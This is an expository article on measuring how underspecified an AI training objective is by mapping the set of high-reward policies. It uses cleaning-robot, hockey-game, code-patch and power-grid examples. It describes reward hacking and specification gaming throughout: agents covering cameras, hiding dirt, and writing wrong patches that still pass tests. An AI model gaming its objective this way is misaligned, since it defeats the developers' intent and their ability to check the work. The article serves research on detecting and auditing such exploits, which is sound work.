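# Mapping the range of high-reward policies to measure how underspecified an objective is

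## What it means for an objective to leave behaviour open

Developers train many AI systems by scoring what the system does and adjusting it to raise the score. The objective is whatever assigns the score. It may be a reward function (a formula written by an engineer), a suite of software tests, a set of written rules that a person or another model applies, or a reward model (a neural network trained to predict what people would prefer). An objective rarely singles out one behaviour, because quite different behaviours can earn the same high score. Whoever set the objective may find only some of them acceptable.

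People have often found unwelcome high-scoring behaviours by accident, after a trained system had already learned one. Mapping the range of high-reward policies means deliberately searching for behaviours that all score well but differ from one another. Researchers hope that the spread of these behaviours will show how much the objective leaves open, and that the search will also reveal hidden ways of cheating. Whether a search can do either depends a good deal on what exactly it counts, so this section defines the terms first. Most of them belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

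### Scores, tolerances and the high-scoring set

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The rule can involve chance, such as turning left at a junction 70% of the time and right 30%. The agent receives a reward for each action, which is a single number, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Because returns vary by chance from run to run, they compare policies by average return, written J(π) for a policy π.

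The same ideas apply outside robotics and games. When a language model writes a program and a test suite scores it, the program corresponds to the policy and the score to the return.

The interesting policies are the ones near the top. Choose a tolerance ε, meaning how far below the best score a policy may fall and still count. The high-scoring set is then:

**H(ε) = { π in Π : J(π) ≥ J(π\*) − ε }**

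Here π\* is the best policy and Π is the collection of policies under consideration. The set contains every policy whose return is within ε of the best. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the same inequality to define a nearly optimal policy. When ε is zero, the set contains only policies that achieve the best return.

Some researchers state the tolerance as a fraction of the best value instead. In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) admit any policy that earns at least a fraction α of that value, so with α = 0.9 a policy must earn at least 90% of it. Lowering α enlarges the set of admitted policies.

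*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) defines the set of near-optimal policies relative to Π, a class of policies that someone might actually deploy. Π could contain every possible policy, or only those that one training pipeline produces. This choice is easy to overlook, but the same objective can seem to leave much more behaviour open over the first class than over the second.

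Researchers also call the high-scoring set the near-optimal set or the Rashomon set. The second name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who used "Rashomon effect" for the way many different models can fit the same data about equally well. However, *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) uses the term only for policies that behave identically but differ internally. Those internal differences don't matter here because this section is about what a policy does.

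### A robot, a camera and ten patches of dirt

Cleaning robots are the standard example in this field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes and disables its vision or covers the messes up. The example below is also hypothetical but includes numbers.

Suppose a robot operates on a floor with ten patches of dirt and has only eight policies available. It earns one point for each patch that is no longer visible in a ceiling camera's picture at the end of the run.

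| What the robot does | Number of policies | Camera score | Patches really removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans everything, by one of four routes | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Cleans, but misses one patch | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Covers the camera | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Hides the dirt under a rug | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Stays idle | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 9, which is a tolerance of one point, seven of the eight policies pass, and two of those seven game the score. A cautious owner might raise the mark to 10. Six policies would then pass, including the two that game the score. The stricter mark removes only a policy that narrowly missed 10 without gaming the score, so the share of passing policies that game it rises from two in seven to two in six.

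Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows something close to this in a simulation. The agent works in a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counts the cells that do not read as dirty. Osei ran two hand-written policies, one that always hides dirt and one that always delivers it, on 20 random layouts. The hiding policy scored the maximum of 24.0 every time but delivered no dirt. The delivery policy delivered an average of 3.6 of the four units and scored an average of 23.9, because it sometimes failed to deliver them all. A pass mark of 24 would therefore have kept every hiding run and rejected some of the delivery runs. Requiring a perfect score is a poor filter when doing the task properly leaves room for mistakes that fooling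 the sensor avoids.

### Underspecified, misspecified, gamed

An objective is underspecified when the policies that satisfy it differ in ways its author cares about. The camera score is underspecified at either pass mark. The four cleaning routes alone would not make it so if the owner has no preference among them. But if following one route knocks over a vase, that policy does its intended job and scores 10, yet is still unacceptable. Amodei and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from side effects like the broken vase, which arise when the objective covers one part of the environment and omits the rest. Underspecification therefore includes side effects as well as reward hacking.

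An objective can also leave behaviour open in a way that the score doesn't reveal. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that answers questions about a table by writing a short program, and earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right. When the question is which nation won the most silver medals, one program picks the row with the most silver, another the row with the most gold, and a third the top-ranked row. All three return "USA" and earn 1, but only the first would still be right on a table where different nations lead in silver and gold.

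An objective is misspecified, which is worse than being underspecified, when it scores an unwanted policy above every wanted one. The camera score is not misspecified, since its exploits only tie with honest cleaning, but a small, sensible-looking change would make it so. Suppose the owner deducts a tenth of a point for each minute of battery use, and that a full clean takes ten minutes, hiding the dirt under the rug takes four, and covering the camera takes one. Honest cleaning then scores 9.0, hiding the dirt 9.6, and covering the camera 9.9. With a tolerance of half a point, the high-scoring set contains only the two exploits.

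Many writers use "misspecification" more loosely, for any gap between the score and the intention. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts these gaps into three kinds: the score gives the right things the wrong weights, uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, or covers only part of the situation. The camera example is of the second kind, since visible dirt stands in for dirt.

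When an exploit ties with the intended behaviour, training may still produce the intended behaviour, and a small extra term in the score can break the tie in its favour. But if the exploit scores higher, a better training algorithm makes the exploit more likely. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that, in reinforcement learning generally, a strong algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed.

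The standard definition of specification gaming, from Krakovna and colleagues, is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a test that is easier to apply: an action counts if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. Under either definition, an exploit counts even if it scores no higher than the intended behaviour. "Reward hacking" is often a synonym, although Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some people reserve it for exploits that arise during training.

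Skalse and colleagues set a stricter condition. They call a score hackable, relative to the true goal, if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie does not count as a reversal. In the robot example, the covered camera beats the honest near miss 10 to 9 on the camera score but loses 0 to 9 on patches removed, so the score is hackable. If the near miss is removed from the list, no reversed pair remains and the score becomes "unhackable" by this definition, even though both exploits still have the top score of 10. A test for reversals and a search for exploits can therefore give different results for the same objective.

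### The measurement in four steps

The proposed measurement goes as follows.

1. Fix a tolerance, which settles what counts as scoring well.
2. Choose a behaviour distance, a measure of how different two policies are.
3. Search for policies that score well and lie far apart by that distance.
4. Summarise the spread, and have a person or an independent check judge what the search found.

The definition of distance in the second step affects the result more than it seems to. If distance compares the paths the robot drives, the six policies that score 10 might all count as different. If it compares the state of the room afterwards, the four cleaning routes count as one and three behaviours remain: dirt gone, dirt under the rug, and dirt on the floor with the camera covered. Neither definition is wrong, but they give different numbers for the same objective. A distance that leaves out the vase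 will never separate the route that breaks it from the routes that don't.

The fourth step is needed because everything on the list already scores well, so the score can't distinguish a clever solution from a cheat. Krakovna and colleagues admit that there is no objective way to do this. They describe a spectrum from clever solutions, such as the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts did not expect but came to admire, to cheats, such as a robot arm that flipped a Lego block over instead of stacking it.

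Electronic Arts has carried out all four steps on a development version of its ice hockey game NHL 26. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) looked for shots that beat the computer-controlled goalie too easily. They set a loose tolerance, dropping a strategy only if its chance of scoring was below 10%. Two strategies counted as different if they used different types of shot, or the same type from spots more than two metres apart. The team trained one agent after another and withheld the reward for any goal that resembled an earlier agent's. Game developers then reviewed the results, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

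For comparison, Fuchs and colleagues also trained 20 agents in the ordinary way, each independently from a different random start, and got only two patterns of play. Anyone judging by those 20 runs alone would have concluded that there were two ways to beat the goalie.

For code, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, treats passing a task's tests as the tolerance. Rajan measures distance by running a submitted patch and a reference solution (a fix known to be correct) on the same inputs and comparing the results. To search, Rajan instructs a language model, the attacker, to write wrong patches that pass the tests. A stronger attacker finds more of these patches, so Rajan recommends naming the attacker when reporting a rate.

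### Three questions that need separate answers

People may want such a measurement to capture breadth, the worst case, or training likelihood. Breadth is the number of distinct behaviours in the high-scoring set, or how much they differ. The worst case is the most harmful behaviour in the set. Training likelihood is the chance that ordinary training produces a particular behaviour from the set.

An objective with larger breadth can be safer than one with smaller breadth. With the pass mark at 10, the robot's objective has a breadth of six policies, or three if only the final state of the room counts. The worst case is probably the covered camera, which leaves ten dirty patches and an owner who can no longer check. Rearranging the furniture so that only one cleaning route is possible reduces breadth to three policies but leaves the worst case just as bad. Putting the camera out of reach and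 removing the rug instead reduces breadth only to four policies, but the worst possible outcome is then a clean floor.

Breadth covers more than one quantity. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between the number of near-optimal models, how much their predictions differ, and how much they differ in the inputs they rely on. A thousand near-optimal models could all make the same predictions, in which case a user would notice no difference between them.

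A similar gap between breadth and harm appears in real data. Rajan compared reference solutions with 873 patches that had entered an open coding agent's training data because they passed their tests. All 873 differed from the reference as text, and 530 behaved differently on at least one input, but a language model that reviewed the relevant differences judged only 60 to be wrong fixes. Most of the differences were harmless, such as a different ordering or format, so counting every patch that differed would have badly overstated the problem.

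Training likelihood is harder to determine, because the table of the robot's eight policies contains no information about it. Osei trained a standard agent on the sensor's score, with some extra reward to help it navigate. The agent learned a policy that scored 23 out of 24 and delivered no dirt. The sensor's score gave it no reason to prefer hiding to delivering, but hiding takes a single action that an agent can find at random, while delivering requires finding dirt, picking it up, finding the bin and dropping it there. One agent on one layout isn't enough to estimate a percentage, but the result suggests that when behaviours score equally, training favours the one that is easier to find by chance.

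An agent may even settle on a lower-scoring behaviour because it is easier to discover. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching program in which an agent crosses a small grid towards a goal worth 10 points, with pits that normally deduct 10. When the pits give 5 points instead, the trained agent ends in a pit in ten runs out of ten. The goal is still the better choice, worth 6.38 after discounting and step penalties against about 4.0 for the pit, but the agent falls into the nearer pit before it has learned what the goal is worth. The result therefore isn't an exploit of the score, although it looks like one. The written score favours a pit only when the pit gives more than 7.774 points. At 20 points, the agent again ends in a pit in ten runs out of ten, and the pit is then the higher-scoring choice.

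This is a problem for the whole proposal. With pits at 5 points and a tolerance of, say, one point, diving into a pit lies outside the high-scoring set, so a perfect map of the set would omit the one behaviour that training reached every time. A map may also include an alarming policy that training almost never finds. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score is far from a guarantee of hacking, and suggest that future work weight hackability by the probability of encountering the policies involved.

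### Where the idea comes from

The proposal combines lines of research that developed largely separately, and each tends to address a different question. One is research on underspecified models, above all *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which showed that models with equal test scores can behave very differently in use. Its method, retraining with small arbitrary changes, samples what training is likely to produce. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have since applied the term to human teaching. They call a feature of a task underspecified when a person's demonstrations don't determine it, as when someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and pays little attention to how close the robot passes to people.

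The search for varied high-reward policies comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers developed "quality diversity" algorithms, which breed collections of good but dissimilar solutions. Zahavy and colleagues, among others, brought the same aim into reinforcement learning. They mostly wanted variety because it is useful, as when a robot that knows several ways to walk can cope better with changed conditions. These methods are relevant to measuring how widely high-reward policies vary, but their designers were mostly not looking for policies that earn reward by cheating.

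Evidence about the worst case has come mainly from lists of examples. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathered 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, 16 of them previously undocumented. The accounts include both welcome discoveries and exploits. Such lists show that many kinds of objective can be exploited, but they were not designed to show how many other exploits a given objective allows.

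## Theory: how to define and compute the size of the high-scoring set

If a problem is small, with finitely many states and actions, and an analyst knows its rules, the analyst can describe every high-scoring policy at once instead of finding them one by one. The high-scoring set then corresponds to a solid with flat faces, and standard software can calculate exactly how far it extends in any direction. Few real AI systems are small enough for this, but the small case shows what the various measures of size mean and how little some of them have to do with harm.

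### Describing a policy by where it spends its time

An occupancy measure gives, for each pair of state and action, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in that state taking that action. Shihab and colleagues define it as:

**d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)**

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

Many lists of shares add up to 1 without describing anything an agent could do, since a robot can't spend time in a room it never enters. The flow constraints rule these out. There is one for each state s:

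**Σ d(s, a) over all a = (1 − γ) · μ₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′) over all s′, a′**

The left side is the total time spent in s. On the right, μ₀(s) is the chance of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the chance that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. So the time spent in a state must equal the time due to starting there plus the time due to arriving there.

Any list of non-negative numbers that meets these constraints belongs to some policy. Dividing d(s, a) by the total for s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. This fails only in states the policy never visits, where the total is zero. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the policy's choices in those states can be anything.

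Because the flow constraints are linear, the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. Each corner comes from a deterministic policy, one that never leaves its choice of action to chance. The score is linear too. Multiply the return J(π) by 1 − γ, which changes no ranking, and call the result v(π). Then:

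**v(π) = Σ r(s, a) · d(s, a) over all s, a**

A policy's score is its average reward, weighted by time. Requiring a score of at least v\* − ε, where v\* is the best possible score, cuts the polytope with another plane. The high-scoring set is the part on the higher-scoring side.

### The exact range of a feature

Suppose the author of an objective cares about one feature of behaviour, such as the time a robot spends near a hazard. Let f(s, a) be 1 for states near the hazard and 0 elsewhere. The analyst then solves a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints:

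**maximise Σ f(s, a) · d(s, a), subject to the flow constraints, d ≥ 0 and Σ r(s, a) · d(s, a) ≥ v\* − ε**

Solving it once as a maximisation and once as a minimisation gives the exact largest and smallest amounts of time near the hazard among all policies above the tolerance. Because the slice is convex, each value in between is also achieved by some high-scoring policy.

Suppose a warehouse robot sorts parcels in one of two places. It earns 1 point per step beside an open stairwell, where the light is good, and 0.95 points per step elsewhere. It starts away from the stairwell, can stay or switch places at each step, and discounts with γ = 0.9. The first step accounts for 10% of discounted time, so no policy can spend more than 90% of its discounted time by the stairwell. A policy that spends a share x of its discounted time there scores 0.95 + 0.05x. The best policy goes there at once,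 stays, and scores 0.995.

With a tolerance of 1% of the best score, a policy must score at least 0.98505, so x must lie between 70.1% and 90%. With a tolerance of 5%, the threshold falls to 0.94525. A robot that never goes near the stairwell scores 0.95, so the range becomes 0% to 90%. The larger tolerance makes the set much broader, but it adds only policies that spend less time by the stairwell than those already included, so the worst case stays the same.

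The method has two main limits. It needs a variable for every state-action pair, which makes it infeasible for a language model. It also handles only features that are averages over time. To compute the probability that a robot ever breaks a vase, the analyst has to add the vase's condition to the state, which enlarges the problem.

### A European power grid, mapped this way

Energy planners apply the same kind of program to problems of realistic size. Their objective is cost, and their equivalent of a policy is a power system design, which specifies how many wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and cables to build, and where. The cheapest design may be politically impossible, so planners want to know what else they could build for slightly more money.

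Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, studied a model of Europe's electricity system with 100 locations and a full year in two-hour steps. They first found the cheapest design, which cost €246 billion a year for a fully renewable system. Then they allowed the cost to exceed the minimum by a chosen percentage and, within that limit, minimised and maximised each technology in turn. Across different cost limits, emission targets and countries, this produced 1,968 near-optimal designs.

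| Extra cost allowed | What planners could then do |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Vary onshore wind by about 200 gigawatts either way, or offshore wind by about 150 |
| 1% | Cut solar capacity by a third |
| 4% | Build no onshore wind |
| 7.5% | Build no offshore wind |
| 10% | Build no solar |

The objective leaves a great deal open even very close to the optimum, but some things were always required. At 10% extra cost, a fully renewable system still needed more than 500 gigawatts of wind, about two thirds of the amount in the cheapest design, along with some hydrogen storage and some grid reinforcement. A handful of sample designs couldn't have established these requirements, because a design outside the sample might not have shared them.

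A weakness of the ranges is that each describes only one technology. Planners can stay within 10% after dropping either onshore or offshore wind, but not both. Similarly, a robot might be able to score well while avoiding either the stairwell or the forklift lane, but not both. A follow-up paper, *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (Neumann and Brown, 2021), addresses some of these interactions by fixing one technology at several levels and finding the range of another.

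The follow-up also tested whether the breadth depended on one set of price forecasts. Neumann and Brown varied costs such as the yearly cost of battery storage, which ranged from €30 to €125 per kilowatt, and solved more than 50,000 optimisation problems. A wide choice of designs remained however costs developed within the ranges they considered. This check is useful for any objective whose parameters are uncertain, as the weights in a reward function usually are.

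### Ranges and volumes can both look complete

Knowing the range of six features only puts the high-scoring set inside a six-dimensional box, and the set may fill little of it. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) maps the set's shape. It maintains an inner solid, built from near-optimal designs already found, and an outer solid that is certain to contain every near-optimal design. In each round, it takes the point of the outer solid farthest from the inner one and finds the near-optimal design closest to that point. It adds this design to the inner solid and, where possible, trims the outer one. The greatest remaining distance from the outer solid to the inner one is an upper limit on how far any undiscovered near-optimal design can be from the inner solid.

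Turan and colleagues tested the method on a model of Switzerland's energy system, looking at the capacities of six technologies. After 144 rounds, it mapped the near-optimal set to within 0.1 gigawatts for each technology. None of the five older methods they tried got within 1 gigawatt in 200 rounds. One of these first found the exact range of each technology and then searched in random directions. It found a region of about the right volume but missed a design with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas. The closest design it found used a lot of wind and no solar, so a planner relying on it could have concluded that a balanced mix was too expensive.

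The farthest gap is therefore a better measure of completeness than either range or volume, and its units are ones a planner understands. It used to be slow to compute, but Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) proved in *G-ORACLE* that the farthest point is always at a corner of the outer solid, which makes it much easier to find. In their tests on a European model with eight technologies, the original method took more than eight hours on this step by round 94, while theirs never took more than seven seconds in 247 rounds.

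All of this depends on the set being convex. The policies that a neural network can represent, or that one training pipeline produces, generally don't form a convex set, so researchers who study them have to use search algorithms without the guarantees convexity provides.

### The share of policies that score well

Statisticians have proposed measuring the high-scoring set by its share of all the models under consideration. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call this the Rashomon ratio:

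**Rashomon ratio = volume of the high-scoring set ÷ volume of the whole class**

When the class is a finite list of models that all count equally, the ratio is the fraction of them that are in the high-scoring set. Otherwise the analyst has to choose how to measure volume, and can weight some models more than others.

The cleaning robot scored by a ceiling camera had eight policies, and six of them earned the top score of 10, so its ratio is 75%. Suppose we add 92 useless policies in which the robot drives in circles and cleans nothing. The ratio falls to 6%, even though the same six policies pass and the same two of them cheat. The ratio is the chance that a policy picked at random scores well, so it depends on the class of policies as much as on the objective.

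Semenova and colleagues also see an advantage in a large ratio. They study predictive models and argue that when many are about equally accurate, some are probably simple enough for people to understand, or satisfy another requirement such as fairness. Similarly, when an objective for behaviour has a large high-scoring set, its designer has more room to add a requirement without losing much score.

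### Counting distinct behaviours: the 252 paths

Shihab and colleagues use a covering number to measure how many different kinds of behaviour a set contains, which its volume doesn't indicate. They define the distance between two policies as the total variation between their occupancy measures, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. This distance is 0 if the policies spend their time identically and 1 if they have no state-action pair in common. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of radius 1 − γ needed to contain every high-scoring policy. Its base-2 logarithm is the occupancy Rashomon capacity, measured in bits, so each additional bit means twice as many balls.

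Their simplest illustration is a six-by-six grid. An agent starts in one corner and earns its reward when it reaches the opposite corner. A shortest path has ten moves, five to the right and five down, in any order. There are 252 such paths, all with the same return, and the base-2 logarithm of 252 is 7.98. Strictly, this is the logarithm of the number of paths, not of a covering number. If the balls were large enough for one ball to hold several similar paths, the capacity would be lower.

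Shihab and colleagues then show how to shrink the set. They choose a reference path, five moves right and then five down, and subtract a penalty from the score of any policy that departs from it:

**new score = v(π) − λ · (distance from the reference path)**

With a tolerance of 0.01, a path stays in the high-scoring set only if its distance from the reference is at most 0.01/λ.

| Penalty weight λ | Paths left | Bits |
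|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 252 | 7.98 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 |

The two paths left at λ = 0.05 are the reference and the path that moves down one step early and then goes right. A more common penalty, which rewards or discourages randomness, wouldn't have separated them, because both paths are deterministic.

The method makes the demanding assumption that someone already has a reference policy that is both trustworthy and optimal under the original objective. If the reference policy is an exploit, the penalty steers other policies towards it. If it is not an exploit but is slightly suboptimal, the guarantee no longer applies. Someone who has a suitable reference policy may also not need the method, since they could use that policy directly. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the reference must be trusted, and that developers of large systems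 would need a reliable way to estimate the distance.

In this grid the penalty also removes 251 paths that nobody had reason to object to. This makes behaviour more predictable, which can be valuable, but going from 7.98 bits to zero prevents no harm.

### Why any positive tolerance admits some bad behaviour

If a policy may involve chance, the high-scoring set always contains some bad behaviour. Take the best policy, worth v\*, and a bad policy, worth v_b. At the start of each run, the agent follows the bad policy with probability p and the best one otherwise. Its average score is:

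**(1 − p) · v\* + p · v_b = v\* − p · (v\* − v_b)**

This stays within ε of the best score as long as:

**p ≤ ε / (v\* − v_b)**

Suppose the best score is 1, the tolerance is 0.05 and the bad policy scores 0. Then p can be as high as 5%, so the agent can follow the bad policy in one run out of twenty and still count as high-scoring, however harmful that policy is. If the bad policy scores 0.9, the agent can follow it in half of its runs.

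Penalising the bad policy more heavily reduces p but never brings it to zero. To reduce p to one run in 10,000 at the same tolerance, the gap v\* − v_b would have to be 500, which means the objective must give the bad policy a score of −499. This protection also depends on the objective's author knowing that the behaviour exists and remembering to penalise it.

The agent in this derivation flips its coin once and then sticks to the result. Skalse and colleagues point out in their work on reward hacking that this differs from flipping a coin at every step. In a hallway, the first agent walks all the way left or all the way right, while the second moves back and forth in between. But because the polytope is convex, an ordinary policy that doesn't depend on any earlier coin flip has the same occupancy measure as the mixture.

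The formula gives only a minimum for how much bad behaviour the tolerance allows, because harm doesn't always lower the score. A robot that cleans perfectly and also reads the letters on the desk loses no score, so it can read them on every run even at zero tolerance. The linear program accounts for this when the feature is "time spent reading letters".

If policies can randomise, a high-scoring set contains some harmful behaviour whenever the tolerance is positive and a harmful policy exists. Measuring how much harm the set allows is therefore more informative than checking whether it allows any. Alternatively, the analysis can cover only a fixed list of policies that someone might deploy, and count a mixture of policies only if it is on the list.

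### When one reward can be gamed relative to another

Skalse and colleagues call a score hackable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies. Whether such a pair exists depends heavily on which policies are available.

Suppose the agent can use any policy, including random ones, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can then avoid every reversal only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return, making it useless as an objective. The result also holds for policies that are nearly deterministic. It still holds if only policies within ε of the best count, for any ε above zero, so comparing only high-scoring policies doesn't make reversals easier to avoid.

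This is because each reward function defines a direction in the polytope along which return increases. If two reward functions define different directions, there is some direction in which one return rises and the other falls. A small step in that direction from anywhere inside the polytope produces a reversed pair.

In the camera example, the camera score reverses no pair of policies until we add a robot that cleans honestly on 95% of its runs and sits idle on the rest. This robot averages 9.5 on the camera score and removes an average of 9.5 patches, while the robot that covers the camera scores 10 and removes none. The camera score reverses this pair, and both policies are within one point of the top score.

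The result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies on the list differ in how they spend their time, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor useless. They prove this by gradually rotating the reward function towards one that would reverse the ranking of two policies, and stopping when the two tie.

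Finding an unhackable score is harder than knowing that one exists. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, each worth one point to its owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

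They also ask when an objective can be a simplification of the true reward, meaning that it may treat unequal policies as equal but never reverses a pair or separates two policies that were tied. For a finite list there is an exact test:

1. Group the policies by true return.
2. Within each group, subtract one policy's visit counts from those of the others. (Visit counts are occupancy measures without the factor 1 − γ.)
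3. Count the independent directions among all these differences, and call the number m.
4. Count the independent directions among the visit counts of the whole list, and call the number n.

A useful simplification exists exactly when m ≤ n − 2. A world with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which a reward function can rank without ties in 12 ways. In each of these rankings, a designer could merge just one pair of policies.

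Variety matters in its own right in this test. Skalse and colleagues explain that a less varied list of policies places fewer constraints on the reward function, which leaves more room to simplify it safely. A guarantee for a very short list is easy to obtain but not worth much. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward is not hackable relative to a set of two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the corrected reward. The proof does not cover any other policy that training might produce.

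A reversal is also weak evidence of danger. The definition counts reversals in both directions, so a score is hackable if it undervalues some very good behaviour, even one the agent would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest counting a reversal only when the true returns differ by more than some margin, which would exclude trivial cases.

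### Many rewards can fit the same evidence

So far we have compared policies under a fixed objective. When developers learn a reward function from people's behaviour or judgements, the objective is also uncertain. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data.

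One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the additions cancel, apart from a term that depends on the starting state, so the best policies stay the best. We therefore can't tell whether a reward has been shaped this way by watching an expert who always acts optimally. Comparisons between complete runs leave less ambiguity. If people make mistakes more often when two runs are close in value, according to a known formula, we can even infer from their mistakes how much better one run is than another. The remaining ambiguity comes from shaping that gives every starting state the same Φ, and from the rewards for situations that no run can reach.

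Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If every reward function that fits the data has the same optimal policies, it doesn't matter which one the developers learn. Skalse and colleagues find that this is true for most of the data sources they study, provided the developers use the reward to find an optimal policy in the same environment.

Two rewards that are equivalent in one environment can differ when the environment changes. Suppose a robot crossing a wet patch on its training floor slips half the time. A reward of 1 for crossing, whether or not the robot slips, averages 1, and so does a reward of 4 for staying upright and −2 for slipping. Some kinds of data can't distinguish these two rewards, but the difference doesn't matter on the training floor. On a floor where the robot slips 90% of the time, crossing still averages 1 under the first reward but −1.4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues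 prove more generally that for any action whose consequences have changed, the learned reward may have any average value.

Variety among reward functions is therefore different from variety among behaviours, since one reward function can have 252 best policies and a thousand reward functions can share a single best policy.

### A large harmless set and a small dangerous one

A hospital robot that carries medicine could be given either of two objectives. The first rewards the robot for arriving at the ward, and all 252 shortest paths across a six-by-six floor are equally good and equally safe. The second requires the robot to follow a fixed route and rewards it when the medicine is no longer in its tray. Two policies achieve this, one by handing the medicine to a nurse and the other by tipping it into a bin. In this example, each objective applies to a class of 1,000 policies.

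| | Any path to the ward | Empty the tray |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring policies | 252 | 2 |
| Logarithm of the count | 7.98 bits | 1 bit |
| Share of the class | 25.2% | 0.2% |
| Range of medicine thrown away | 0% to 0% | 0% to 100% |

Both the count and the share make the safe objective look far more worrying than the other one. Only the range of a feature that the hospital cares about puts the two objectives in the right order. None of the four rows shows how likely training is to produce the robot that uses the bin.

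### The objection that the numbers are arbitrary

A sceptic could say that these measurements mostly reflect the analyst's choices. Raising the tolerance from 1% to 5% lowered the minimum share of time a robot could spend by a stairwell from 70% to zero. Adding useless policies to the class lowered a Rashomon ratio from 75% to 6%.

The distance measure is the most flexible choice. The policies in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* all learned from the same expert's recorded decisions, and a formal check confirmed that they behaved identically in the task. They therefore count as one policy under any distance based on behaviour in that task, but as many under a distance based on the internal workings of the networks. The first count isn't obviously the right one, because combining several of these networks sometimes gave better results than a single one when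 conditions changed. That could hardly happen if they still behaved identically.

An objective has no single breadth, and a figure such as "8 bits" means little without the tolerance, distance and class used to compute it. But an analyst can avoid choosing an arbitrary distance by building one from features that matter to the objective's author. Energy planners already do this. Their models often have well over 100,000 variables, most of which concern the hour-by-hour running of the system, but they examine only a few totals, such as the amount of onshore wind. They treat two designs with the same totals as the same because the people making the decision would too.

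The tolerance is easier to deal with. Neumann and Brown reported ranges at eight levels of extra cost, from 0.5% to 10%, so readers could see at which level each option became available. An auditor could do the same for a reward function, reporting the most time a policy could spend near a hazard at each of several tolerances and stating which policies were included.

Choosing the features in advance still leaves out whatever the author forgot, like the vase in the cleaning example. Occupancy measures also leave out whatever a policy would do in states it never visits. Two robots with identical occupancy measures in the warehouse could act quite differently in a building where the stairwell is on the other side.

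## Retraining experiments: equal scores, different behaviour in new conditions

Nobody can describe the high-scoring set of a large neural network exactly, but a developer can sample it by training the same network several times. If the copies score nearly the same but behave differently in new conditions, the objective does not determine that behaviour. Most experiments of this kind use classifiers, models that assign a label to an input such as a photograph. The trained model stands in for the policy, and its accuracy on examples kept out of training stands in for the return.

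### One pipeline, many models

D'Amour and colleagues released the founding study in 2020 and published a revised version in 2022. In the revision, they define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data.

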